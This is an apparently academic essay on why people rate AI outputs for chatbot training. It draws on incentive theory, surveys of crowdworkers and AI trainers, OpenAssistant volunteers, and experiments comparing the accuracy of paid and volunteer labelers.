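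In Holmstrom and Milgrom's own example, a bonus for finishing a home remodel on time could make the contractor less courteous and less attentive to detail. Their result is so stark because they treat all attention as interchangeable. Real raters would probably still do some checking out of habit or pride, but the direction of the effect is plausible. The effect also depends on the developer being unable to see the checking, so a developer that could measure accuracy well might safely pay for accuracy.

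Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working "up to some limit" and need incentives only beyond it, which would explain why a rater on a fixed wage works at all. Below the limit, workers don't mind how they divide their time, so they follow the employer's wishes. The model treats enjoyment as coming from work in general, so an hourly rater told to check dates will check them. The heteromation account makes a different prediction about tedious work. It suggests that people enjoy particular parts of a task, and if so, the same rater will drift back to the interesting parts.

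A different problem is that small payments can produce less effort than no payment. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a 50-question quiz that depended mostly on effort. Every student got 60 shekels for turning up. One group of 40 got nothing more, and the other three groups got 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Students with no bonus averaged 28.4 correct answers, but those with the smallest bonus averaged only 23.1. The larger bonuses produced averages of 34.7 and 34.1. In a second experiment, pairs of teenagers collected money for charity. They raised an average of 239 shekels when unpaid, 154 with a 1% commission and 219 with a 10% commission.

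Gneezy and Rustichini think that an offer of money changes how people see the task. People who aren't offered money do what seems appropriate, but those who are compare the pay with the effort, and a tiny payment looks like a bad deal. Developers could easily make the mistake of offering one. When 53 other students played the employer in the quiz, 46 chose to pay the smallest bonus.

The evidence for the drop is weak by the usual standard, with p-values of about 0.09 for the quiz and 0.10 for the collection. Much of the quiz result also came from students who barely tried. Eleven of the 40 with the smallest bonus scored below 16, compared with six of those with no bonus. Without these students the averages were 30.7 and 33.1, a gap that could easily be chance. Everyone in the quiz also got a fee for attending, so the "unpaid" group resembles raters on a fixed wage more than volunteers, for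 whom the charity collectors are the better comparison.

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which concerns the kind of motivation people have as well as the amount. They argue that a reward can weaken enjoyment if it feels like control, while feedback that makes people feel competent can strengthen it. Gneezy and Rustichini describe an early experiment in which Deci had students play with a puzzle in three sessions and paid one group for solutions in the second. When both groups could play freely in the third, the students he had paid spent less time on the puzzle than the others. Deci measured later interest, though, while Gneezy and Rustichini measured performance with the bonus still on offer.

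Under the theory, people can also accept the purpose of a dull task as their own. A rater might check dates carefully because wrong dates mislead users. This seems to contradict the prediction that raters neglect tedious work. But a defender of heteromation could reply that helping users is a satisfaction too, since Ekbia and colleagues include altruism in their list. If every careful act is taken as proof of a hidden reward, no result can refute the prediction. To test it, researchers would have to ask raters which parts of the task they find rewarding before measuring their effort.

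People can also be motivated by pay and enjoyment at the same time. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, reviewed four decades of research on how the two relate to performance, and distinguished the quality of work from its quantity. Studies of raters should do the same, since a bonus could increase the number of comparisons but lower their quality.

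A developer could test the accounts against each other reasonably well by paying raters by the hour, asking them to check facts as well as judge style, and offering half of them an extra cent per comparison.

| Account | Hourly pay only | With the extra cent |
|---|---|---|
| Heteromation, as extended here | Raters judge style with care and skimp on the facts | Little change, since a cent adds little to either pay or enjoyment |
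| Holmstrom and Milgrom | Raters divide their time as the developer asks | More comparisons and less checking |
| Gneezy and Rustichini | Most raters make a reasonable effort | More raters barely try |
| Self-determination theory | Care depends on whether raters accept the purpose of checking | Less care if the cent feels like pressure |

The results might not fit a single row. Raters could neglect facts when paid hourly and neglect them more when offered the extra cent, in which case heteromation and piece-rate economics would both be partly right.

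### Random errors and one-sided errors

The accounts also differ on what a careless vote looks like. Suppose 70% of attentive raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 20 of every 100 votes are careless. A gets 56 of the 80 attentive votes. If the careless votes are random, A gets about 10 of those too and finishes with about 66. If they all go to B, A finishes with 56.

More generally, let *p* be the share of attentive raters who prefer A, and *q* the share of votes that are careless. A's expected share of all votes is

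$$\text{random: } p(1-q)+\frac{q}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{one-sided: } p(1-q)$$

As long as some raters pay attention, random votes shrink A's lead without reversing it. Votes that always go to B reverse it once their share of the total, *q*, exceeds 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is the share of attentive raters who prefer A. That threshold is about 29% when *p* is 70% and falls to about 9% when *p* is 55%.

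A developer can largely make up for random errors by collecting more data, but not for one-sided errors. In the example with one random vote in five, about 60% more votes would restore the original confidence that A is ahead.

Random votes can still disturb a leaderboard, where many models have similar scores and each has a limited number of votes. Zhao and colleagues followed three of the 64 models in a set of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, one model rose five places, another fell five and the third did not move. When they made 10% of the votes favour the model they were following, each of the three rose at least four places. The 10% is an assumption, because they had no way to estimate how many real visitors vote at random.

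Piece-rate economics, at least as researchers have applied it to AI feedback, treats low effort as random error. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, a rater who isn't paying attention flips a coin. The paper contrasts such raters with strategic ones in earlier research, who misreport their preferences to pull the result towards their own interests. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, include a gentler version, which adds a level of commitment θ, from 0 to 1, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

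$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

At θ = 1 the rater is fully attentive, and at θ = 0 the choice is random. Between the two, a partly attentive rater still gets most of the easy comparisons right. If 98% of attentive raters would choose A over B, a rater at θ = 0.5 chooses A about 88% of the time, whereas a rater who flips a coin half the time chooses it only 74% of the time. If attentive raters split 70 to 30 in favour of A, both raters choose A about 60% of the time, and neither kind of inattention makes B the more likely choice at any level of effort.

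These models leave out a rater who saves effort by following a simple rule. Always clicking on the left-hand answer does little harm if the site places the answers at random, because the errors then fall equally on both AI models being compared. Always choosing the longer or more flattering answer is nearly as quick, but it favours whichever AI model writes that way. Raters who care only about money can therefore produce one-sided errors too, so such errors would not by themselves confirm the heteromation account. The account predicts more specifically that raters who look for enjoyment will take shortcuts that favour the answers they enjoy, so the bias should be stronger among people who came for enjoyment than among people who came for pay.

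The difference also affects how a developer can catch careless raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking whether raters agree with themselves, which should expose someone who answers at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend gold questions that look like ordinary tasks but have a very certain answer. Those would catch the same rater only if the shorter answer were correct on some of them.

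## Why do raters take part?

The first prediction is that people will rate AI outputs for low pay if they find the task satisfying. Most of the evidence on this comes from surveys and interviews, many of them with people who do other kinds of small online tasks. People's stated reasons for working also need to be interpreted carefully.

### Benefits are not the same as reasons

In 2015, Nardi, Ling Jiang and Christian Wagner published a survey of the benefits that Mechanical Turk workers saw in their work. Of the 499 workers who gave usable answers, 86% named money. About 63% of the whole group named money along with another benefit, and about 23% named only money.

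Most of these workers evidently valued the site for more than the pay. The other benefit may not have been an affective reward, since a person can value flexible hours and a new skill while finding the tasks dull.

Even a sincere mention of enjoyment doesn't show that enjoyment keeps someone working. Suppose two workers both list enjoyment and pay as benefits of sorting photographs. One needs the money, and might carry on if the photographs were replaced with spreadsheets but would leave if the pay stopped. The other might do the opposite. A survey of benefits can't distinguish the two, and it also misses everyone who has already quit because the work was boring or badly paid.

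In *More Than Money*, Chen, Suri and Gray (2019) surveyed 1,729 workers between December 2013 and July 2015 on four platforms: Mechanical Turk, the microtask site UHRS, the sales-research firm LeadGenius and the subtitling site Amara. Workers chose their main and second reasons for working from a list that included earning money, filling spare time, being their own boss, gaining experience for a future job and learning new skills. So few people chose a sixth option, having a sense of purpose, that the researchers dropped it from the analysis. The list had no option for enjoying the tasks, so the survey may understate enjoyment as a reason.

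People with other ways to earn were more likely to rank another motive above money. Younger and better-educated workers did so more often, as did those whose households had several sources of income. Workers outside the United States also did so more often, which is surprising if one expects people in poorer countries to care more about pay. Chen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for India. Some Indian workers may feel uncomfortable ranking money first, as earlier research had suggested. Or those who own a computer, have an internet connection and know enough English to use these sites may already be fairly secure financially. If the first explanation is right, the national difference partly reflects what people feel comfortable saying, which is a good reason not to take such answers too literally.

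Chen and colleagues also found no statistically detectable link between any of their measures of motive and weekly hours, after allowing for age, education, country and other differences. The platform mattered much more. Using Mechanical Turk was associated with working about seven more hours a week, and using Amara was associated with working nearly ten fewer, possibly because some sites have more work to offer. These figures cover only people who had already joined a platform, so enjoyment could still affect who signs up.

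In a later study, *Understanding the individual labor supply and wages on digital labor platforms*, Jiang, Deng and Wagner (2024) surveyed 306 Mechanical Turk workers and compared their motives with how much they worked and earned. Enjoyment and the wish for money each had a limited effect, so the results don't favor a purely economic account. How workers used their earnings was more informative. Spending on subsistence and spending on things they could do without were both associated with higher wages.

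### How low is the pay?

Ten years ago, Mechanical Turk paid so little that money seemed a poor explanation for why people worked there. *Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018) estimated workers' average wage at $3.13 an hour and the median at $1.77, about a quarter of the US federal minimum wage at the time. A few people earned much more, which raised the average. These figures do not describe what AI developers pay now, but they are the background to most of the research on why people do microwork.

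Workers may not have known how little they earned. In *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021) described the unpaid time workers spend finding good tasks, writing to the people who post them and managing payments. Someone who earns £6 for an hour of tasks but spends another 20 minutes looking for them really earns £4.50 an hour. A worker who has never calculated this hasn't knowingly traded income for enjoyment, so we would overestimate how much they value the enjoyment if we inferred it from their low wage.

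The first prediction also assumes that satisfaction can make up for missing pay, but research suggests the two may work together instead. Durward, Blohm and Leimeister (2020), in *The Nature of Crowd Work and its Effects on Individuals’ Work Perception*, surveyed workers on 23 German platforms and found that better tasks improved people's view of their working conditions only once the pay was fairly high. They think workers read good pay, but not low pay, as a sign that someone appreciates their effort.

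If that applies to raters, making a badly paid rating task more interesting would do little to persuade people to do it, and the prediction would fail for the workers it was meant to describe. But Durward and colleagues measured people's opinions of their working conditions. People who dislike their conditions often keep working, so the finding weakens the prediction but doesn't refute it.

### Extra money and spare time

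Among paid workers, the best support for the prediction comes from Britain. In *‘Neither work nor leisure’*, Muldoon and Apostolidis (2023) surveyed 1,189 people in January 2022 on Prolific, which mostly offers paid surveys, and on Clickworker and Mechanical Turk, which offer a wider range of tasks, including some for training AI. Although 95% of these workers earned less than the UK minimum wage and almost two-thirds earned less than £4 an hour, 59% were satisfied or very satisfied.

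Three-quarters of them got less than a tenth of their income from microwork, and 90% did it for under ten hours a week. Most of the 17 workers interviewed from Prolific and Clickworker said it wasn't "real" work. One compared it to looking at Facebook. A well-paid engineer did it to learn about unfamiliar things, such as how companies market glasses. Others used it to relax after work or to fill time they would have spent on their phones. People who see a task as a hobby don't compare its pay with a wage, which helps explain how they can be content with so little.

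A semi-retired interviewee also didn't think of microwork as a job, but added, "I certainly wouldn't be doing it if I wasn't getting paid". For someone like this, a small payment is enough to make the activity worthwhile, but they would stop if it were unpaid. That differs from Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments, where people offered a tiny payment could do less than people offered none.

People most liked being able to choose when and where to work. Ekbia and Nardi's list of rewards has no obvious place for this. It includes cognitive stimulation, which the engineer enjoyed, but flexibility comes from how the work is arranged, not from the task. If a developer replaced an amusing rating task with a boring one, the engineer would leave, but a teacher who logs on for a few minutes between planning lessons might not mind. Choosing one's hours is a non-monetary reward, but it gives a worker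 no particular reason to care about the answers being rated.

Satisfaction was lower among people who relied on microwork as their main income or spent more hours on it. Muldoon and Apostolidis did not follow the same people over time, so unhappy workers may have had worse luck with jobs in general. Still, the pattern fits what the interviewees said, since it is easy to treat a task as a hobby when nothing important depends on it.

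### Volunteers who trained a chatbot

Non-monetary rewards are easier to study among volunteers because they receive no wage. The largest well-documented case in AI feedback is OpenAssistant, an open project that collected conversations for training chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, producing 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The project told volunteers clearly that the data would be public.

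OpenAssistant's volunteers could write an opening prompt, reply to it as the assistant, or continue the conversation as the user. They also scored messages for qualities such as helpfulness and humour, and ranked competing replies. This scoring and ranking was almost the same job as rating AI outputs, except that most of the replies they ranked came from other volunteers.

The site gave points for finished tasks and published daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Much of the credit for a reply depended on how other volunteers later judged it. A reply earned extra points if they ranked it highly, and could lose points if they marked it as spam or voted it down. The points could not be spent, unlike the Influence points in *League of Legends*, but the organisers considered giving high scorers first access to the more engaging tasks, which would have made interesting work a reward.

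Volunteers did much of the quality control as well. Several people checked each opening prompt before it could start a conversation, and the site combined several independent rankings of the same replies into one. Moderators reviewed messages that volunteers reported. They also used a private leaderboard, the "Trollboard", of the people whose contributions had drawn the most complaints, so that a small team could find troublemakers quickly. The organisers banned people who pasted in answers from ChatGPT, but they admit that some of this text probably remains.

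Volunteers preferred some tasks to others. So many people wanted to write opening prompts that the organisers held a lottery to choose among them. Of the 66,497 conversations in the full dataset, 52,159 were single prompts that the lottery had not yet selected. No task was paid, so pay can't explain this preference. Convenience might, because a prompt takes much less time to write than a researched answer.

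Many volunteers said they most enjoyed replying as the assistant, which was demanding work on a wide range of subjects. The organisers did not rely on this enjoyment alone and offered extra points to make up for the effort. Neither the most oversubscribed task nor the one that many people liked best was a rating task. The site could assign tasks at random, weighted towards what the project needed, and this probably brought in ratings from people who had come mainly to write.

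A survey of 270 volunteers also separates enjoying the tasks from being glad to have done them.

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm glad I contributed | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| The tasks were enjoyable and engaging | 62% | 28% | 10% |
| The tasks were repetitive | 41% | 37% | 21% |

At least a third of these people were glad to have taken part without agreeing that the tasks were enjoyable. Many may have cared about the result, a free dataset that anyone could use to build a chatbot. Ekbia and colleagues would count this as altruism, so it fits their account. But a developer could not produce this reward by making the task more fun, and a company that keeps its data private might find it hard to offer.

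The 270 respondents, about 2% of everyone who took part, were probably keener than average. Kilcher and colleagues recruited them through an announcement on the project's chat server, where active volunteers were more likely to see it and reply. People who tried one task and left disappointed were unlikely to be there to answer.

### Most volunteers do very little

A small number of heavy users supplied a large share of OpenAssistant's data. The organisers warn that the data probably over-represents these people's values and interests. In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni measured this kind of imbalance in seven citizen science projects that began in 2010 on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify galaxies, transcribe ships' logbooks and do similar jobs for scientists. In each project's first 180 days, the busiest 10% of volunteers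 supplied 71% to 88% of the work, averaging 79%.

On average, each of the busiest volunteers did about 34 times as much as each of the others. They took 14% less time per item, but most of the difference came from working more hours. Only 27% of volunteers came back after their first day. The other 73% contributed 15% of the classifications.

Why volunteers first visit and why they return are therefore separate questions. Curiosity or a news story can bring someone to a site once, and activity on the projects jumped after publicity, such as a *Time* magazine article about one of them. Returning day after day probably takes a more lasting motive, but the website's records don't include people's motives. Even among committed volunteers, those active on at least seven days, the average gap between visits grew from about five days at the start to about eight.

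Volunteers can still save an organisation a great deal of money. Sauermann and Franzoni counted 100,386 users across the seven projects and 129,540 hours of unpaid work, worth about $1.55 million at $12 an hour. Users averaged only about 80 minutes each. A project that depends on enjoyment or goodwill can get a lot of cheap labour if it keeps finding new people and keeps a few of them.

OpenAssistant may have had a similar distribution, although its volunteers did more varied and often harder work. They were also an unusual group, as 89% of the annotators identified as male and their median age was 26. An interest in open-source AI probably attracted many of them, and the same rewards might not attract a broader public. Visitors to public comparison sites have another motive, since they get free answers.

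### What paid AI trainers say

Cunningham (2026), in *Teaching AI to think*, an article for the payroll company Deel, counts more than 70,000 paid AI trainers at over 600 organisations by the end of 2025. Their work ranges from simple labelling to checking medical answers, and their pay from $15 an hour for annotators in the Philippines to $100 an hour for physicians.

Two recent surveys of American workers had quite different findings. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting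 at their computers for tasks, and only 30% received pay when no tasks were available.

Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which appears on the website of the data company Scale AI, describes a more comfortable workforce. In its survey, 84% of annotators had at least a bachelor's degree and 94% had other professional or academic activities. Most cited income (94%) and flexibility (91%) as reasons for doing the work. Nearly three-quarters hoped to use their new skills in later jobs in AI and technology.

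Both organisations have an interest in the result. The union recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have favoured people with grievances, while Scale AI benefits if annotation looks like a pleasant way for graduates to top up their income. Both descriptions may well be accurate for the people they reached, but we can't tell from either survey how many American raters are in each position. Oxford Economics estimates that the industry gave nearly 200,000 people in the United States a way to earn money in 2024, so the union's 160 respondents would be fewer than one in a thousand.

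The surveys differ, but in all of them workers value flexibility as well as pay. Flexibility can mean different things. For a graduate student, it may mean earning money between classes. One of the union's interviewees, who works on Google projects, had left a campus job after catching COVID three times, with worse lasting symptoms each time. The interviewee said that some colleagues have a disability or an illness and "need this job and it's not just a paycheck". Here a non-monetary benefit did affect the choice of work, but the benefit was safety rather than satisfaction. Similarly, the women in Irani's example reported abuse on Twitter to protect themselves.

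The interviews contain some evidence of interest and pride. Workers had made friends online, and some who rated AI answers were frustrated that they couldn't give detailed feedback that might have improved the system, which suggests they cared about the result. Many wanted to keep their jobs if pay and conditions improved. Others had reasons to dislike the work's purpose. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

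Lack of alternatives is also a commonly reported reason for taking part outside the United States. A researcher writing for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia and found that insecure job markets and low social status had pushed young people with digital skills into labelling. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, nearly all of whom worked on language models. According to the article, the companies keep wages to a bare minimum and cut the rate for overtime.

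There is the least evidence about why specialists take part. Their high pay suggests that companies can't recruit many doctors on interest alone, but interest may still be one of their motives. A physician who accepts $100 an hour may normally earn more, and could be accepting less out of curiosity about AI or for the convenience of working from home. Katya, the writer who turned to Mercor after losing marketing work to automation, also had professional skills, but her choice depended more on which jobs were left.

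### Does the first prediction hold?

Thousands of volunteers rated and ranked answers for OpenAssistant without pay, and the queue of unused prompts suggests that people do more of a task when it appeals to them. But most volunteers in comparable projects stop almost at once, and many of those who stay may do so because they care about the result. A developer who wanted free ratings month after month would need a cause that people believe in or a constant supply of new volunteers.

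The prediction is partly right for people earning extra money. British microworkers accept very low pay and are often content, and several enjoy the tasks. But much of their satisfaction comes from flexible hours, and some would leave if the small payments stopped. A fair test would make the task duller while keeping the hours and pay the same. If these workers stayed, flexible hours would matter more to them than the satisfaction Ekbia and Nardi describe.

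The prediction is least accurate for people who depend on the income. Some enjoy parts of the job or take pride in it, but the surveys offer little evidence that this is why they accept low wages. British microworkers who relied on the money were less satisfied than the rest, and many of the American data workers were struggling to pay their bills. Ekbia and Nardi's wider account is consistent with this because it also includes money and coercion. A better job offer would probably lead more of these raters to quit than a duller task would.

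## Do non-monetary rewards make raters more careful?

People can enjoy rating AI outputs and still rate them badly. One prediction inferred from Ekbia and Nardi's account is that raters who work for satisfaction will take care over the parts of a task they like and skimp on the tedious parts. Surveys can't test this, because researchers have to change the reward and then check the work. Most who have done so used pictures, since they can check a count of tumour cells in a picture but have no comparable way to settle which of two chatbot answers is better.

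A rater who tries harder might rate more items, spend longer on each one or get more of them right, and any of these can happen without the others.

### Working for a good cause

Earlier research had found that higher pay made online workers more willing to accept a task, or quicker to finish it, without improving the result. In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011) tested whether a good cause could improve work when money did not. They varied the pay and presented the task to some workers as a way of helping others. The good cause improved the quality of the work, while higher pay again increased only the amount done.

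Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested a similar idea and got a less encouraging result for accuracy. They hired 2,471 people on Mechanical Turk, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, to click as close as possible to the centre of every cell in medical images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes, and the task was dull and easy to do sloppily. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image and one cent less for each image after that, down to 2 cents, and could stop after any image.

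Chandler and Kapelner randomly gave workers one of three descriptions of the job. Some were told that they were marking cancerous tumour cells for researchers who had more images than they could label, and were thanked for their help. Others got only the instructions, which called the cells "objects of interest". The rest got the same instructions and a warning that nobody would keep their work.

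| | Good cause | No explanation | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre, average per worker | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

The good cause clearly increased the quantity of work, raising the share of workers who labelled at least five images by 8.5 percentage points, or nearly a quarter. The differences in hourly earnings were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that people will accept less money to work for a good cause.

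The good cause had a doubtful effect on accuracy. The average workers in the two groups differed by 2.5 points, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Chandler and Kapelner counted every image equally and allowed for country, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Part of the reason may be that workers who had labelled more than ten images were about 14 points less accurate, and the good cause produced more of these workers. Accuracy rose by about 4 points among Americans, which was borderline statistically significant, and did not rise among workers in India.

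Workers who were told that their labels would be thrown away showed the opposite pattern. They labeled about as many images as the group given no explanation but were 7 points less accurate. This drop may have had more to do with the lack of checking than with the work feeling pointless. The workers knew that nobody would check their labels, which Chandler and Kapelner point out removes any incentive to click carefully, and those who finished did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful or enjoyable than the group given no explanation did. Raters who suspect that nobody reads their ratings are in much the same position.

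The experiment tested a sense of helping more than fun. American workers who were told the task served a good cause rated it 1.3 points more meaningful on a five-point scale but only 0.3 points more enjoyable. The experiment also combined purpose with thanks, so we can't tell from it how much a little recognition achieves by itself. The results fit the prediction about tedious work fairly well, since workers who felt they were helping completed more images without clicking much more precisely. But they may have focused on quantity because they thought that was what researchers with too many images needed.

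Chandler and Kapelner had expected purpose to matter less in India. In an earlier survey of Mechanical Turk, 41% of American workers said they did tasks for fun, compared with 20% of Indian workers. But the researchers found no clear difference between the two countries in how much the good cause affected whether people started or how many images they completed. People's stated motives may therefore be a poor guide to which rewards will motivate them.

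### When volunteers learn why they are needed

Volunteers responded differently to a similar message. For *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, Lyons and Zhang (2019) worked with the volunteer science site Zooniverse to invite 3,300 of its users to classify 1,061 rangeland photographs taken by herders in northern Kenya. Volunteers answered six questions about each photograph, such as whether it showed trees, green grass or animals.

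Zooniverse emailed three versions of an invitation, each to 1,100 randomly chosen people. The first gave no particular reason to help. The second stressed the result, and said that contributions would help "the advancement of crowd science and machine-learning algorithms". The third stressed the labour, and said that volunteers would help the researchers "replace the hiring of university student research assistants", which is an open description of heteromation. The project page linked from each email carried a similar extra sentence.

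Similar numbers of people took part in each version: 61 with the plain invitation, 72 with the message about results and 64 with the one about saving labour. Volunteers who saw the plain invitation classified more than twice as many photographs per person as those who read about saving labour, but they were less accurate than both other groups. They got all six questions right on 35% of photographs, compared with 49% for volunteers who read about results and 45% for those who read about labour. Only the gap between 35% and 49% was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The gap between 35% and 45% had a p-value of about 0.16.

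Volunteers spent about the same total time on the task whichever invitation they received. Giving them a reason to help seems to have led them to spend that time on fewer photographs, especially in the group that read about labour, which took significantly longer on each one.

This is not clearly better for the researchers. After Lyons and Zhang adjusted the number of classifications for accuracy, the three versions did not differ significantly. They calculated that with 260 volunteers per version and the same averages, the plain invitation would have scored significantly higher than the labour message. A developer who can average many independent ratings might reasonably prefer the plain invitation, but one who relies on a single person's judgment of each answer would want the slower volunteers.

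A sense of purpose brought more work of similar quality on Mechanical Turk, but less work of better quality on Zooniverse. The Mechanical Turk workers were paid for every image, which gave them a reason to keep going that the volunteers did not have. Timing may also matter, because the paid workers learned about the cancer research after accepting the job, whereas Zooniverse users read about the purpose in the invitation. The message could therefore have affected which Zooniverse users took part. The Zooniverse result also depends on only 197 people. The Mechanical Turk experiment deserves more weight on whether a sense of purpose makes people already doing a job more careful, and it found little improvement.

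### How to pay for attention

Purpose has to be compared with the alternatives, and how a developer pays can have a large effect on its own. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues used a task from Planet Hunters, a Zooniverse project that looks for planets around distant stars. Volunteers study graphs of a star's brightness, looking for the dip that occurs when a planet passes in front of the star and blocks some of its light. Small dips are hard to tell from ordinary variation. The researchers could check the answers because astronomers had added artificial dips to some of the graphs.

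They recruited 356 workers on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to be paid by the graph, by the dip they marked or by the minute. None of the payments depended on accuracy. Accuracy here means both precision, the share of a worker's marks that are real dips, and recall, the share of real dips that the worker finds. Someone who marks everything will have high recall and low precision.

| Payment | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall |
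|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 1.97 cents per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| None (Planet Hunters volunteers) | about 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |

Workers did more of whatever earned them money. Those paid by the graph hurried and missed the most dips, while those paid by the mark reported more dips that were not there. Workers paid by the minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than those paid by the graph, and did better on both measures of accuracy. This is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. Hourly earnings differed little, at $4.80 for workers paid by the minute or by the mark and $5.58 for those paid by the graph.

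Mao and colleagues set these rates after a pilot in which workers paid per mark averaged about $11 an hour because they marked so many dips. They don't think the workers were necessarily dishonest. A person who earns money for every dip may subconsciously see more of them in an ambiguous graph. A developer who paid raters for each factual error they flagged in a chatbot's answer might well have the same problem.

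Still, the workers were less focused on money than they might have been. Mao and colleagues had set limits that kept workers from earning money by idling for an hour or clicking through a graph in one second, but workers still had plenty of room to be careless. When asked why they had stopped, a significant proportion said they were worried about the quality of their work. Some feared that the employer would reject it, which would lower their approval rating and keep them from getting other jobs. Others seemed to want to provide good data. Reputation and conscience can therefore motivate workers even under a simple payment scheme, so a researcher who compares "paid" with "motivated" workers is comparing groups that each have a mix of motives.

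Mao and colleagues cite an experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in which higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. They also cite an experiment by Christopher Harris in which rewards and penalties tied to performance improved the quality of work.

In 2011, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen made the most direct comparison of social and financial rewards for raters, testing 14 financial, social and mixed schemes on Mechanical Turk. According to Mao and colleagues, the two schemes that produced better work made a rater's pay depend on other people's answers. Most of the others had weak effects, and accuracy varied a lot with the difficulty of the question. This counts against the idea that a friendly appeal alone will make raters careful. But basing pay on other people's answers can reward raters for guessing the popular answer, which is a problem if a developer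 wants to know what each rater thinks.

### Volunteers and paid workers on the same task

The unpaid volunteers in Mao and colleagues' comparison had looked at the same graphs earlier. They found slightly more of the real dips than any paid group, but workers paid by the minute made fewer false marks. The volunteers' time of about 50 seconds probably overstates how long they spent looking for dips, because they may also have answered other questions about the graph on Planet Hunters. On this evidence, workers paid by a suitable method do about as well as enthusiastic volunteers.

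Volunteers did relatively better when the dips were hard to see. On the easiest graphs, they made more false marks than workers paid by the graph or by the minute. On the hardest graphs, they were more precise than workers paid by the graph or by the mark, and found far more dips than those paid by the graph. Interest in astronomy may have kept them looking when the dips were not obvious. Practice could also explain the difference, because some Planet Hunters volunteers were keen amateur astronomers who wrote their own analysis software, while the Mechanical Turk workers had only a short tutorial.

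*Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science* (Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger gap. The study analysed a project by Healthy Gulf, a non-profit that protects the US Gulf coast. Participants judged whether aerial photographs of Louisiana wetlands showed a particular pattern, such as shoreline erosion or damage from shipping. In the main set, 835 volunteers and 156 paid Mechanical Turk workers labelled the photographs, and experts from Healthy Gulf reviewed every photograph.

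The volunteers' majority vote matched the experts' on 89.6% of photographs, while the paid workers' majority vote matched it on only 70.4%. Answering "no" every time would have scored 67.1%. The volunteers had cast almost nine times as many votes per photograph, but their accuracy fell only to 86.5% when Gandhi and colleagues cut their votes to the same number as the workers'.

Piece rates can't explain why the paid workers did so badly, since each received a flat $1.30 however many photographs they labelled. They still labelled more than the average volunteer. For part of the project, volunteers could see how many of the 387 photographs they had finished, which roughly doubled the number they labelled. A sense of progress can evidently get people to label more photographs, but it may not make them look harder at each one.

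Gandhi and colleagues also examined an older set of photographs, in which the experts reviewed only the ones where the volunteers' majority disagreed with the workers'. The experts sided with the volunteers on 74.6% of these photographs, but answering "no" every time would have matched the experts on 75.9%. The volunteers' advantage may therefore just come from saying "no" more often.

A similar gap appears in work with text and facts. *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025) studies Drafty, the researchers' public spreadsheet of computer science professors, which anyone can edit. In spring 2023, they compared edits by ordinary visitors with edits by workers hired through Prolific. Visitors' edits were 1.9 times as accurate for hard-to-find information and 1.5 times as accurate where the edit needed specialist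 knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues also asked both groups to choose between pairs of imaginary tasks that differed in features such as pay, length, difficulty and interest. Pay mattered most to the hired workers, while visitors cared most about whether a task seemed interesting, ethical and helpful to others. In both groups, accurate contributors tended to favour interesting tasks and tasks that helped people. This is some of the best evidence for a link between affective rewards and accuracy, because the pattern appears among paid workers as well as volunteers.

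The finding doesn't show that interest made people more accurate. Someone who already knows a lot about computer science departments will probably find the spreadsheet more interesting and also make fewer mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may pick the worthy task more readily on a questionnaire than when they need the money.

### Better people or better effort?

None of these comparisons randomly assigned people to volunteer or paid groups. Healthy Gulf recruited its volunteers through environmental networks, webinars and a river conference, where people are likely to know something about wetlands. Students use Drafty to look for supervisors, and presumably notice mistakes about departments they know. Such people might have been just as accurate if they had been paid a modest wage.

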